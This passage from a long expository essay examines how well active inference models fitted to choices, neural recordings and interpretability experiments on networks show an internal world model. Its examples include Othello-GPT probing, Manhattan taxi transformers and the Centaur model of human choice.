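(24/4 + 20) / (1/4 + 1) = 20.8,

whereas an average with fixed weights would still settle at 22. The realist can also predict that the lizard uses μ for more than one purpose. If it also digs deeper when the burrow is warm, raising μ should affect its digging as well as its walking. A separate reflex for each action would give no reason to expect this.

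None of this requires μ to represent anything about the future. Byrnes distinguishes a thermostat, which "predicts" a constant temperature only in the sense that it brings one about, from a weather-forecasting computer, which produces a signal now that should match a different signal later. Suppose the lizard's burrow has a sunny exit and a shady one. If the lizard has an explicit predictive model, its internal states before it sets off should depend on which exit it is about to take and match what it will feel there. In *From allostatic agents to counterfactual cognisers*, Corcoran, Pezzulo and Hohwy propose that an organism is cognitive only if it can detach itself from the present in this way and consider what would happen if it acted differently. This criterion would exclude the governor, and probably many organisms that the free energy principle covers.

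Friston notes that adding three approximations to the free energy principle gives predictive coding, a theory of how neurons carry predictions and errors. Because of these additions, an experiment on neurons could contradict the theory. If researchers looked in the right places and found no cells that carried predictions or errors, that would be strong evidence against predictive coding, but an observer could still describe the brain as minimising free energy, as Baltieri and colleagues did with the governor.

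## What is learned when active inference models are fitted to choices?

Researchers can also test active inference on people's choices, which are much easier to collect than recordings from neurons. Friston and colleagues compare the free energy principle with the principle of least action. A physicist can use the principle of least action to calculate the path of a particular ball, but it gives no instructions for throwing one. Similarly, to predict what a particular person will do, a researcher has to specify a generative model for that person. Friston and colleagues say that committing to a specific model can amount to committing to a specific theory, which could be false.

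### Scoring two slot machines

Suppose a woman plays two slot machines. The left one pays a coin 60 per cent of the time. The right one is either good, and pays 80 per cent of the time, or bad, and pays 20 per cent of the time. A researcher who wants to model her choices writes down:

1. the hidden states, which are that the right machine is good or that it is bad;
2. the likelihood, or how often each machine pays in each state;
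3. the transitions, which here say that a good machine stays good and a bad one stays bad;
4. her preferences, written as probabilities, say 0.75 for a coin and 0.25 for nothing;
5. her initial beliefs, say 0.5 that the right machine is good.

Heins, in *Tutorial 1*, an introduction to a software package for active inference, labels the last four A, B, C and D.

The model then gives each plan a score called its expected free energy, G. A plan scores well if G is low. *Inferential planning in the frontal cortex* describes the agent as pursuing both utility and a reduction in uncertainty, and G has a term for each:

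G = −E[ln C(o)] − E[KL(q(s | o), q(s))].

Here *o* is an outcome the plan might bring, C(*o*) is the preference for it, and *s* is the hidden state. The first average is higher when the plan is likely to bring preferred outcomes, and the minus sign means that a higher average lowers G. The second is the information gain, the average divergence between what she would believe after the outcome and what she believes now. If she played the right machine, getting a coin would raise her belief that the machine is good from 0.5 to 0.8, and getting no coin would lower it to 0.2. She would learn nothing about the right machine by playing the left one.

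| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a coin | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Average of ln C(*o*) | −0.727 | −0.837 |
| Information gain | 0 | 0.193 |
| G | 0.727 | 0.644 |

The right machine has the lower G, although it is less likely to pay on this pull. If her preference for a coin were higher, at 0.9, the left machine would have the lower G.

### From scores to parameters

People don't always take the option with the best score, so the researcher adds a choice rule. A common one is

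P(right) = 1 / (1 + e^(−γ(G_left − G_right))),

where γ, the precision, measures how closely her choices follow the scores. If γ is 6.4, she should choose the right machine 63 per cent of the time. The researcher multiplies together the probabilities the model gives to all the choices she made, and adjusts the parameters until the product is as high as possible.

Daunizeau, den Ouden and colleagues (2010), in *Observing the Observer (I)*, set out this general approach. They distinguish a person's perceptual model, which describes how she forms beliefs about the hidden state, from the response model, which predicts what she does given those beliefs. A companion paper, *Observing the Observer (II)*, explains that if people act optimally given their beliefs and a loss function, a researcher can calculate how probable their behaviour was. Both models are necessary. *Human exploration strategically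 balances approaching and avoiding uncertainty* notes that a Bayesian observer model can't predict which option people will explore without a rule for choosing.

Suppose the woman meets 100 new pairs of these machines and tries the right one first 63 times. A preference for coins of 0.75 and a γ of 6.4 fit this result perfectly, but so do a preference of 0.8 and a γ of 9.8. The researcher could tell these two pairs of values apart by telling her that another right-hand machine pays exactly half the time, so that she has nothing to learn from it. She should then choose the left machine 67 per cent of the time under the first pair of values and 80 per cent under the second.

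But the fit can't show that she thinks the machines take turns at being good, because the researcher's model already assumes that they don't. It will still return a value for her preference and for γ. *A step-by-step tutorial on active inference and its application to empirical data* (Smith, Friston and Whyte, 2022) describes the framework as flexible enough to model any cognitive process. This flexibility is convenient, but it also means that a good fit supports the researcher's particular model much more than it supports active inference in general.

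### Against reinforcement learning

To learn whether active inference explains choices better than something else, researchers fit rival models to the same data. The usual rival is reinforcement learning, which in its simplest form keeps a running estimate of what each option is worth and adjusts it after each reward. Ideally, researchers compare models by their evidence, the probability that each gave to the data before anyone adjusted its parameters. This penalises models that could have fitted almost anything. In practice they often use approximate scores. With *k* parameters, *n* choices and a best likelihood of L, two common ones are

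BIC = *k* ln *n* − 2 ln L and AIC = 2*k* − 2 ln L,

and lower is better for both. Suppose that after 100 choices a model with two parameters has a ln L of −60, and one with three has −58. The BIC slightly favours the smaller model, by 129.2 to 129.8, but the AIC favours the larger one, by 122 to 124. This happens with real data too. When the researchers behind *Dopamine encoding of novelty facilitates efficient uncertainty-driven exploration* compared two learning rules for a two-option task, neither had a consistent advantage by the BIC, but one was clearly ahead by the AIC.

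A result favouring active inference can also be hard to interpret because researchers test many models of each kind. *Computational Mechanisms of Learning and Forgetting Differentiate Affective and Substance Use Disorders* compared seven reinforcement-learning models with eight active inference models that differed in their parameters. If one of the eight performs best, it has outperformed the other seven active inference models as well as the reinforcement-learning models. *The neural correlates of novelty and variability in human decision-making* let the three terms of expected free energy have different weights for each participant. This may describe people better, but it gives up one of the theory's more distinctive claims, that information and reward are measured in the same units. The model could fit someone who cared only about reward by setting the weight on information to zero.

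The two kinds of model can also predict the same choices. A reinforcement learner with a bonus for untried options could choose the right-hand slot machine just as often on the first pull. *Prediction in action* reports a frequent criticism of active inference, that it is hard to extract distinctive predictions that could be false. One such prediction is possible here. If the right machine pays once and then fails once, the woman's belief returns to 0.5 and her information gain returns to 0.193, but a bonus that shrinks with every pull will have shrunk twice. However, this prediction depends on the assumption that the machine is either good or bad. If the researcher had assumed that the machine's chance of paying might take any value, the information gain would also tend to shrink with every pull.

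### Checking the method on invented data

Researchers can check their methods on simulated data. In parameter recovery, they generate choices from a model with known parameter values, fit the same model to those choices, and compare the estimates with the known values. In model recovery, they generate data from each candidate model, fit all the candidates to each data set, and count how often the model that generated the data is selected.

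*Cognitive Effort in the Two-Step Task* (2025) studied a task in which one choice leads, with some probability, to one of two further choices. It combined active inference with a drift-diffusion model, which treats a decision as evidence building up to a threshold, to predict response times as well as choices. The researchers hoped this would help distinguish several ways of learning. But model comparison often favoured simpler versions of the full active inference model, even on data the full model had generated, probably because the full model contained all their learning rules. The other active inference models were correctly identified only modestly more often, while the reinforcement-learning model was identified every time. So this method would probably recognise a reinforcement learner, but it couldn't reliably establish which kind of active inference someone was using.

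Model recovery also depends on how noisy people's choices are. In *On Agentic Behavioral Modeling* (2026), once the simulated choices were noisy enough, a different model fitted one model's data best, whatever the learning rate. A model that can be recovered from simulated players who choose consistently may therefore be hard to recover from distracted patients. Testing models on new choices doesn't fully prevent this kind of error. In a small pilot in *Better Behavioral Prediction, More Faithful Model Ablations?* (2026), the model that best predicted held-out choices wasn't always the one that had produced them.

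A tougher test includes data from models that don't use active inference. *Active Inference with Reusable State-Dependent Value Profiles* (2025) describes a model-recovery experiment with data from three active inference models and two simple learners that aren't Bayesian. Each produced five runs of 400 trials, and the better option changed every 40 trials. If active inference models fitted the simple learners' choices well, that would suggest the models were too flexible for a good fit to mean much.

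Passing these tests shows that the method would find the right answer if one of the candidates were true, but not that one of them is true. The experimenter who considered only the map and the lamp rule had the same problem until her colleague suggested smell as another explanation.

### Patients on a runway

Researchers have used these methods most in psychiatry. In *Computational Mechanisms of Approach-Avoidance Conflict*, Mehta, Hakimi and colleagues (2025) tested whether results from an earlier sample of 478 people would replicate in a sample of 480, many of whom had depression, anxiety or a substance use disorder.

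On each of 60 trials, a participant moved a figure to one of nine positions on a runway. In the most important trials, one end offered an unpleasant picture and sound with two, four or six points, and the other offered a pleasant picture and sound with no points. The probability of each end's outcome rose from 10 to 90 per cent as the figure moved closer to that end. The points weren't worth any money.

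The model had two adjustable parameters. "Emotion conflict" is the number of points needed to make up for the unpleasant picture and sound. "Decision uncertainty" measures how weakly choices follow the model's scores. For someone with an emotion conflict of 3, the unpleasant end is worth 6 − 3 = 3 when it offers six points and 2 − 3 = −1 when it offers two. She should therefore move fully towards it for six points and fully away from it for two.

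| | Healthy | Depression or anxiety | Substance use disorder |
|---|---|---|---|
| People at the start | 97 | 208 | 175 |
| Emotion conflict at the start | 3.53 | 2.97 | 1.69 |
| Emotion conflict a year later | 3.75 | 2.90 | 1.75 |
| Decision uncertainty at the start | 3.96 | 4.14 | 5.26 |
| Decision uncertainty a year later | 3.22 | 3.51 | 3.63 |

As in the earlier sample, both groups of patients had lower emotion conflict than healthy people, and the difference lasted a year and came mainly from women. But neither group differed reliably from healthy people in decision uncertainty this time, and most of the earlier links between the task and later changes in symptoms failed to replicate.

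The parameters do seem to measure something. Emotion conflict correlated at 0.72 with people's reports of trying to avoid the unpleasant pictures, and decision uncertainty correlated at 0.42 with reports of finding the choices difficult. Emotion conflict was also fairly stable over a year, with a consistency of 0.70, where 1 would be perfect. *Long-term stability of computational parameters during approach-avoidance conflict* explains that doctors need this kind of stability if they are to use such a task to measure the effects of treatment. But people's average position on the runway, which can be calculated without a model, was about as stable in most kinds of trial.

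Mehta and colleagues also used the two parameters, together with age and sex, to predict diagnoses. The balanced accuracy was 0.71 for distinguishing people who had only depression or anxiety from people who had only a substance use disorder, compared with 0.47 for age and sex alone and 0.5 for chance. This is encouraging, but they did not test whether average positions would have predicted diagnoses as well.

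It is also doubtful that much of this depends on active inference. In the study's model, the participant knows where the figure is and what kind of trial it is, so no position offers any information about the hidden states. The second term of expected free energy is then zero everywhere, and the model should choose much like one that maximises expected value with some randomness. The study did not compare its model with any other, but on this task the value-maximising model would be almost the same.

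The assumed structure also affects what the parameters mean. Because expected value changes steadily along the runway, the best position is always at one end, unless every position is equally good. Someone who chose the middle as a compromise between points and pictures would therefore get a high score for decision uncertainty even if she had no doubts.

The low emotion conflict in patients was surprising because people with anxiety often avoid unpleasant things. Mehta and colleagues suggest that patients may hate to miss a reward, may respond less to unpleasant pictures, or may collect points because they think the experimenters want them to. These explanations are very different, but each would lower the same parameter. *Active Inference in Psychology and Psychiatry* describes theories of depression as false inference, in which patients misjudge how uncertain or changeable the world is.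 The runway model can't test those theories because it assumes that all participants have the same correct beliefs about the task and differ only in preference and randomness.

### Neurons in a dish

In *Experimental validation of the free-energy principle with in vitro neural networks*, Isomura, Kotani and colleagues (2023) recorded a system's internal activity instead of its choices. They grew neurons from rat embryos on a dish with 64 electrodes. Two hidden sources switched on and off at random, and 32 of the electrodes gave the neurons pulses that depended on these sources. Half of the 32 followed source 1 with a probability of 75 per cent and source 2 otherwise, and the rest did the reverse. During 100 sessions lasting about 14 hours in total, some neurons came to respond mainly to source 1 and others mainly to source 2, although no electrode carried either source alone.

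The researchers modelled each culture as a simple one-layer network. They had already proved that the quantity such a network reduces is the same, in the long run, as variational free energy under a particular generative model. Under this equivalence, the neurons' activity stands for a belief about the sources, the connection strengths for beliefs about how the sources produce the pulses, and the firing threshold for the prior probability that a source is on. They estimated the model from the first ten sessions and used it to predict the other 90.

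The predicted connection strengths for the last session correlated strongly with the strengths estimated from recordings, with an error below 4 per cent. By their own measure, Isomura and colleagues also predicted more than 80 per cent of the neurons' responses in that session. *Dissociated neuronal cultures as model systems for self-organized prediction* calls these results the most direct evidence yet that cultured networks perform this kind of inference. Isomura and colleagues accept that merely describing the neurons as Bayesian would not have been enough, since the free energy principle can arguably describe any biological data. Predicting 90 sessions of learning is a much harder test than fitting choices already made.

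However, the researchers calculated the connection strengths from the same kind of responses they were predicting, rather than measuring the connections directly. For example, if a group of neurons produced 75 per cent of its response while a certain electrode was giving pulses, the calculated excitatory strength from that electrode would be ln(0.75/0.25), or about 1.1. They also used all 100 sessions to decide which neurons preferred which source, so the later data had some influence on the predictions.

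The 4 per cent error is less impressive than it sounds. It is the squared error divided by the squared size of the connection strengths, after a formula has mapped them to values between 0 and 1. If half of these values were 0.4 and half 0.6, guessing 0.5 for every connection would also give an error just under 4 per cent. The strong correlation is better evidence, because a constant guess couldn't produce it.

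Isomura and colleagues also used drugs to change the neurons' excitability. Bicuculline increases it and diazepam reduces it, and both drugs made the neurons worse at learning to distinguish the sources. Raising the prior for each source from 0.5 to 0.8, or lowering it to 0.2, also impaired learning in a simulation. This supports the idea that excitability acts as a prior, but many ways of disturbing neurons would impair their learning. The estimated prior is also just the average of the neurons' rescaled responses, so a drug that makes them fire more will tend to raise it regardless of the drug's other effects.

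A rival description also makes exactly the same predictions. The model's learning rule strengthens connections between cells that are active together, with a correction that keeps activity in check. Since the network's own quantity and free energy are the same, a biologist could predict everything from this rule without mentioning beliefs. Isomura and colleagues reply that free energy determines the right balance between the two parts of the rule, and that simpler versions correspond to biased priors and fail to separate the sources. That is a good reason to use the theory when looking for learning rules, even if the neurons' behaviour can't show that the Bayesian description is the correct one. The cultures also couldn't act on the sources, so the experiment tested inference and learning but not the use of expected free energy to choose between plans.

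## Do neural networks that behave as if they knew the world contain a model of it?

The researchers who grew neurons in a dish could record the neurons' activity, but couldn't set each neuron to a chosen value. With an artificial network, a researcher can read every internal value, change any of them and run the network again on the same input. This makes artificial networks good for testing how well behaviour indicates what is inside.

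### A network that learned Othello from lists of moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. A move is legal only if it traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was a list of the squares where the players had put their discs. The researchers trained the network, called Othello-GPT, only to predict the next move, and never gave it a board or the rules.

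After training, the network's first choice of move was illegal in 0.01 per cent of cases, compared with 93 per cent before. To check whether it had memorised games, Li and colleagues trained another copy without the games that begin with one of the opening moves, a quarter of all possible games. The second copy's error rate was only 0.02 per cent.

This behaviour doesn't show that the network represents the board. The argument about minimal machines implies that two openings that allow different moves later must leave the network in different states. But a transformer can use the whole list of moves for each prediction, so the list alone can distinguish the openings. The network might work out the legal moves from the list without representing the colour of each disc.

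### Reading the board, then changing it

Li and colleagues looked for the board with probes. A probe is a small separate program that learns to predict some fact about the world, such as whether square E6 is black, white or empty, from a network's internal values. A linear probe only multiplies these values by weights and adds them up, while a nonlinear probe is a small network in its own right. The lowest error rates in any layer were:

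| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 26.7% | 20.4% |
| Nonlinear probe | 25.4% | 1.7% |

A successful probe is weak evidence of an internal model, partly because the network may not use the information that the probe finds. The probe may also do the work itself. Suppose a device merely stores the last two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, each of which is 1 for a pulse and 0 for no pulse. A nonlinear probe could learn to calculate

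*x*₁ + *x*₂ − 2*x*₁*x*₂,

which is 1 if the number of pulses is odd and 0 if it is even. The probe would always be right about parity, although nothing in the device had worked it out. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises the same doubt about Othello-GPT, that the probe may have computed the board. The untrained network is a partial check, because the same kind of probe did badly there. But training might only have stored the moves in a form that makes the board easier to calculate.

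In 2023 Nanda and colleagues found that a linear probe works well if it classifies discs as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) calls this an egocentric perspective. This explains why the first linear probes, which classified discs by colour, failed. A disc that belongs to the current player is black on Black's turns and white on White's, so to identify its colour the probe would have to combine ownership with whose turn it is. A linear probe can't do this for the same reason it can't calculate parity.

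*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) rechecked this result and found that the linear probe is right 99 per cent of the time. Some of that accuracy is easy to achieve, since anyone who knows who played where could guess many squares correctly without working out which discs have changed colour. If such guesses were right for 88 per cent of squares, for example, the probe would have achieved (0.99 − 0.88) / (1 − 0.88), or about 92 per cent, of the possible improvement over guessing. The actual improvement was also 92 per cent of what was possible, so the probe isn't just recovering a list of moves.

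Li and colleagues also changed the network's internal values, which gives stronger evidence. If a row has an empty square, then a white disc, then a black one, Black can play on the empty square because this traps the white disc. If the middle disc were black, the move would trap nothing in that row and would usually be illegal. So if the network uses its representation of the middle disc, changing that representation from white to black should remove the move from its predictions.

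In each test, the researchers adjusted the network's internal values in five layers until the board decoded by the nonlinear probe differed in one square. They then let the network finish its prediction and counted the legal moves it missed and the illegal ones it included, judged by the altered board. In 1,000 positions that could occur in a real game, the network averaged 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 without the adjustment. In 1,000 positions that no legal game could reach, it averaged 0.06 errors, compared with 2.59.

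If the network had not used this information, the change would have made no difference, just as moving the four-state parity machine from state 0 to state 2 does not change its display. The impossible positions are especially good evidence because the network can't have memorised what to do in them. The adjustment might have altered more than the one square, but *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that the later, simpler linear edits had the same effect.

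Whether this counts as a world model depends on the definition. According to *MetaOthello* (2026), researchers who study the insides of networks have largely settled on a weak definition, in which a world model is an internal representation from which the hidden state, here the board, could be reconstructed. Othello-GPT meets that standard. A world model in the stronger sense also predicts what state would follow an action. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises evidence that the network first updates its representation of the board after each move, then uses it to find the legal moves, and that it represents which discs have just changed colour. So it works out the result of a move that has been played. To find legal moves it must also detect which squares would trap a disc, but these experiments don't show that it works out the whole board that would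 follow a move not yet played, as a player does when planning ahead.

### Taxi rides through Manhattan

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained transformers to give directions in Manhattan, using the start and end points of real taxi rides. Their street map had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training example gave an origin, a destination and a list of compass directions. One network learned from shortest routes, another from routes that were shortest after random changes to street lengths, and a third from random wandering.

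The network that learned from shortest routes found the true shortest route for 97 per cent of new journeys, and nearly every turn each network predicted was legal. But a system can predict legal moves without knowing much about where it is. Vafa and colleagues describe a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000 discs, and the only rule is not to choose a full column. A program that picks columns at random, without keeping a record of the board, makes legal moves in over 99 per cent of positions. Two different boards may allow the same moves until hundreds more discs have been dropped.

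Their better tests rely on the Myhill–Nerode theorem from automata theory. Like Moore's work on minimal machines, it implies that any two distinct states of such a machine differ in what can follow them, which here means the sequences of further moves they allow. The compression test takes two routes that lead to the same intersection, with the same destination, and checks whether the network allows the same continuations after both. The distinction test takes routes that lead to different states and checks whether the network finds the continuations that are allowed after one but not the other. A perfect score is 1 on every measure below.

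| Network learned from | Next turn legal | Probe finds intersection | Compression | Distinction (share of true differences found) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Altered shortest routes | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Random wandering | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The compression test is strict. It counts a continuation as allowed if the network gives each turn in it a probability above 1 per cent, so a turn given 1.1 per cent after one route and 0.9 per cent after the other counts as a failure. Vafa and colleagues also tried other thresholds. Still, although a probe could nearly always read the third network's location from its internal values, in half the tests the network treated two routes to the same place as if they led to different places. Its location therefore didn't fully determine what it would do next.

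The researchers also tried to draw the map that each network's directions implied. They used real streets wherever possible and added a false one only when they could not otherwise fit the directions. The third network's map included streets labelled north-west that ran east, and many that could exist only as flyovers. Correct directions with random mistakes added at the same rate gave a map much closer to Manhattan's, so random mistakes alone do not explain the network's map. But the drawing is an as-if description, because it assumes that the network follows a single map, and the network may not contain anything like one.

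The first network's fault caused failures when it was forced to take detours. When the researchers replaced 1 per cent of its turns with random legal ones, the share of its journeys that remained valid fell from 99 to 69 per cent. With 10 per cent replaced, it fell to 8 per cent. The third network completed 97 per cent of its journeys even with half of its turns replaced, although its reconstructed map had looked incoherent. Such a map is therefore not a reliable sign that a network will fail to complete its journeys. In these results, the ability to tell places apart was a better predictor of how well a network handled detours.

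These findings all came from observing the networks' behaviour. The detours serve the same purpose as moving the lamp in the rat's maze. Probing the networks' internals had not revealed the problem.

Vafa and colleagues gave the same tests to Othello-GPT. The version trained on random games did well on both the compression and distinction tests, and kept making legal moves after the researchers forced unexpected moves on it. A version trained on championship games did badly on both tests and failed at once after forced moves, although the two versions had looked similar on the older tests. Experts avoid most legal moves, so its training games covered much less of what the rules allow.

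### Orbits without forces

Johannes Kepler could predict where a planet would be without knowing about gravity. Isaac Newton's laws explained the orbits Kepler had described and also applied to many other problems. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that predicts orbits has made the same step from prediction to general laws. They trained a transformer on planets' positions in 10 million simulated sequences, and its predictions for new solar systems were almost perfect (*R*² above 0.9999).

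They then trained it a little further on a new task and looked at how it extended what it had learned. A network that already represented masses, distances and velocities should find it easy to learn about forces, since Newton's law is simply

F = G*m*₁*m*₂ / *r*².

When trained on 1 per cent of the true forces in our solar system, the network predicted the rest poorly. The researchers also trained it on forces in 10,000 solar systems and used a program to search for a formula that fitted its predictions. The program found a different formula for each of five samples. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. The same search recovered Newton's law from a comparison system that started with the true masses, positions and velocities.

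Such a program will return some formula for almost any predictions, so the strange formulas don't show that the network contains five laws of gravity. The comparison also gave the other system an advantage, because the network needed the planets' masses to calculate the forces, and the positions it had learned from contained very little information about them. A heavier planet feels a stronger pull but is also harder to accelerate, and these effects cancel, so a planet much lighter than its sun follows nearly the same path whatever its mass. The lack of information about mass might explain why the predicted forces were the wrong size, but it is hard to see why three of the five formulas would leave out distance if the network used Newton's law.

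Vafa and colleagues applied a similar test to Othello. They gave each board an arbitrary label of 0 or 1, trained networks on a few examples, and checked whether different games leading to the same board received the same label. A transformer already trained on Othello scored 0.70, while one with no earlier training scored 0.71. The transformer already trained on Othello did worse on whether different boards tended to receive different labels, scoring 0.62 against 0.84. When the researchers trained networks to output the whole board, the predicted board often contained mistakes but still implied exactly the right legal moves. The networks had recovered "enough of" the board to do their original task.

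Changing Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board changed the moves it predicted, which shows that it uses the representation to predict moves. The later experiments show that similar networks don't readily use the board to learn something else. These findings are compatible. A rat might likewise use its knowledge of a layout to find food, but learn no faster because of that knowledge when the experimenter starts rewarding it for visiting the corners.

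### The same skull from two networks

Testing the taxi networks on the right journeys revealed their faults, but two networks can also give the same output for every input that anyone intends to give them. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares networks that each draw one picture. Each network takes the position of a point and returns its colour, so the finished picture shows its response to every input on the grid.

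Two neural networks with the same structure draw skulls that look identical. The first came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors chose the pictures they liked and a program produced variations of the networks behind them. Kumar and colleagues started the second with random weights and trained it in the usual way to reproduce the first network's skull.

The two networks are very different inside. In the bred network, left–right symmetry appears in the early layers and remains through the last, and separate units correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. In the other network, the pattern becomes symmetric only at the final layer. Changing a single weight in the bred network might open the skull's mouth or make it wink, while changing one in the other network distorts the picture without altering it in any meaningful way.

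A very small example shows how this can happen. One network calculates 2|*x*|, and another calculates

2·max(0, *x*) + 2·max(0, −*x*).

The two networks give the same output for every *x*. Changing the 2 in the first network to 3 makes its graph steeper on both sides, but changing the first 2 in the second network to 3 makes its graph steeper only on the right. The symmetry is part of how the first network works, but in the second it depends on two separate numbers that happen to be equal. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) makes the more general point that two representations can be equivalent in everything we observe but differ once we intervene.

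Kumar and colleagues call the second kind of interior "fractured" and "entangled". A useful feature might be spread across several units, so they checked whether the interior looked disordered only because they had examined units one at a time. They still found disorder when they divided up the activity in other ways and when they changed many weights at once. But they studied only three pictures in detail. The bred networks had also survived because people liked them and their offspring, which may favour networks whose pictures vary in sensible ways. Extending the finding to large language models is a big step. Their example is GPT-3, a model from 2020, which correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers but got the same sum wrong with chickens, ducks and geese. They say that such mistakes can disappear in larger models while the fractures remain. The skull shows that this is possible, but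 it means that correct answers can't count against the hypothesis, so testing it requires examining the network's interior.

An outsider could also learn about the two networks' internals by training both to draw a new picture, such as a wider skull. The bred network should need fewer changes. An animal's policy already includes how it would learn from later experience, so two animals with internals this different would probably behave differently at some point. The drawing networks don't learn unless a researcher trains them, so this difference in learning never appears in their ordinary outputs.

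### Pictures that only the network recognises

Some mixtures of red and green light look exactly like pure yellow light to us, because they have the same effect on our eyes. Different stimuli that a system can't tell apart are called metamers. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) made metamers for networks that recognise objects or spoken words, and tested whether people could recognise these metamers.

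Researchers recorded a network's internal values at one stage while it processed an input such as a photograph. They then gradually adjusted random noise until it produced nearly the same values at that stage. Because later stages depend only on earlier ones, the network treated the two pictures alike from there on. If a stage kept only the average brightness of two neighbouring points, it could not distinguish a pair with brightnesses of 3 and 7 from a pair where both were 5.

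If people's vision discards the same information as the network, they should put the new picture in the same category as the photograph. They usually did when the two matched at an early stage of the network. When the two matched at the last stages, people choosing among 16 categories did little better than chance for all ten visual networks, and many of the pictures looked like noise. Results were similar for the two speech networks. Four of the first five visual networks had ranked among the top eleven on a benchmark for predicting brain activity, so predicting brain activity well didn't guarantee that a network discarded the same information as people.

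Photographs alone would have made people and networks seem more alike than they are, because both name most photographs in the same way. The metamers reveal a difference in behaviour, but researchers could find them only by using the network's internal values. Even if people recognised all of a network's metamers, the network might still respond to differences that people ignore. *MAME*, a later method, uses people's responses to guide the search for metamers.

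People also had most trouble with the metamers that other networks failed to recognise. Feather and colleagues infer that each network ignores some things that its task doesn't require it to ignore. The first five visual networks each had peculiarities, even though they had learned the same task from the same photographs and so came about as close to sharing a niche as two systems can. Changes to the training or design made the metamers easier for people to recognise, but never as easy as natural images.

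### Predicting what people will choose

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) describes Centaur, a more ambitious attempt to match human behaviour. Centaur is the language model Llama 3.1 with extra training on Psych-101, a collection of 160 psychological experiments written out as text, with over 10 million choices by about 60,000 people. Given an experiment's instructions and a person's choices so far, Centaur predicts that person's next choice.

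The researchers scored each model by the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the choice the person made. A lower score means better prediction.

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialised psychological model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people in familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Familiar task with a third option | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
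| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

A score of 0.44 corresponds to a typical probability of e^(−0.44), or 0.64, and 0.56 corresponds to 0.57. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one of the experiments where the researchers compared them. Part of its advantage may come from the method of comparison, because each specialised model used one set of parameters for everybody, whereas Centaur could use a person's earlier choices in the same session to predict later ones.

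Centaur also behaved much like people when it played on its own. In a task with two slot machines, it scored 54.1 points on average, compared with 52.8 for people, and explored uncertain options to a similar degree. After the extra training, its internal values predicted brain activity better than Llama's did. This comparison is a probe from the network to the brain, and it has the same weakness as other probes, because two systems can carry the same information and use it differently.

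Critics have objected mainly to calling Centaur a model of cognition. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that it models behaviour without cognition, because it proposes no mechanism and could be trained on almost any data, including data that didn't come from people. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) says that Centaur's creators assume functionalism without defending it, and that a test of outputs alone may not distinguish a cognitive system from a non-cognitive one. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues tested Centaur and found that its short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's, according to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*. A further study, covered in Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, suggested that Centaur was just very good at memorising patterns.

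Binz answered the general doubt in The New York Times (2025). In one experiment, people watched games and predicted the players' moves. They did well when the players were human and badly when a statistical equation produced the moves. Centaur showed the same pattern, with 64 per cent accuracy for human players and 35 per cent for artificial ones. Binz took this to mean that Centaur had picked up on something important for human cognition.

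This is good evidence that Centaur has learned regularities specific to people, but not that it produces them the way people do. Even shared mistakes are weak evidence of that, because Centaur was trained to reproduce people's choices, including their mistakes. This is a version of the gaming problem. The tests on new tasks make simple memorisation less likely, but a system can generalise from human choices without being structured like a human mind.

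Binz and colleagues themselves say that the next step is to turn Centaur into a theory, and they propose to examine its internal values to generate hypotheses about people. They also used it to improve an ordinary psychological model of an experiment in which people chose between two products, each with four expert ratings. The researchers started with a rule that counted the positive ratings and used the best expert to break ties. Among the choices that Centaur predicted well and this rule didn't, they found that people sometimes followed the best expert even when there was no tie. A model that combined the two considerations had an AIC of 71.7 (lower is better), compared with 181.7 for the original rule and 72.5 for Centaur.

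*Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) took this idea further. AI agents developed theories of choice from fifty experiments, each with 25 participants simulated by Centaur. The researchers then tested the theories on ten experiments with real people, and report that theories built this way can generalise to humans. The support for such a theory comes from the experiments with people, so it can be right about them even if Centaur arrives at its choices in a completely different way.
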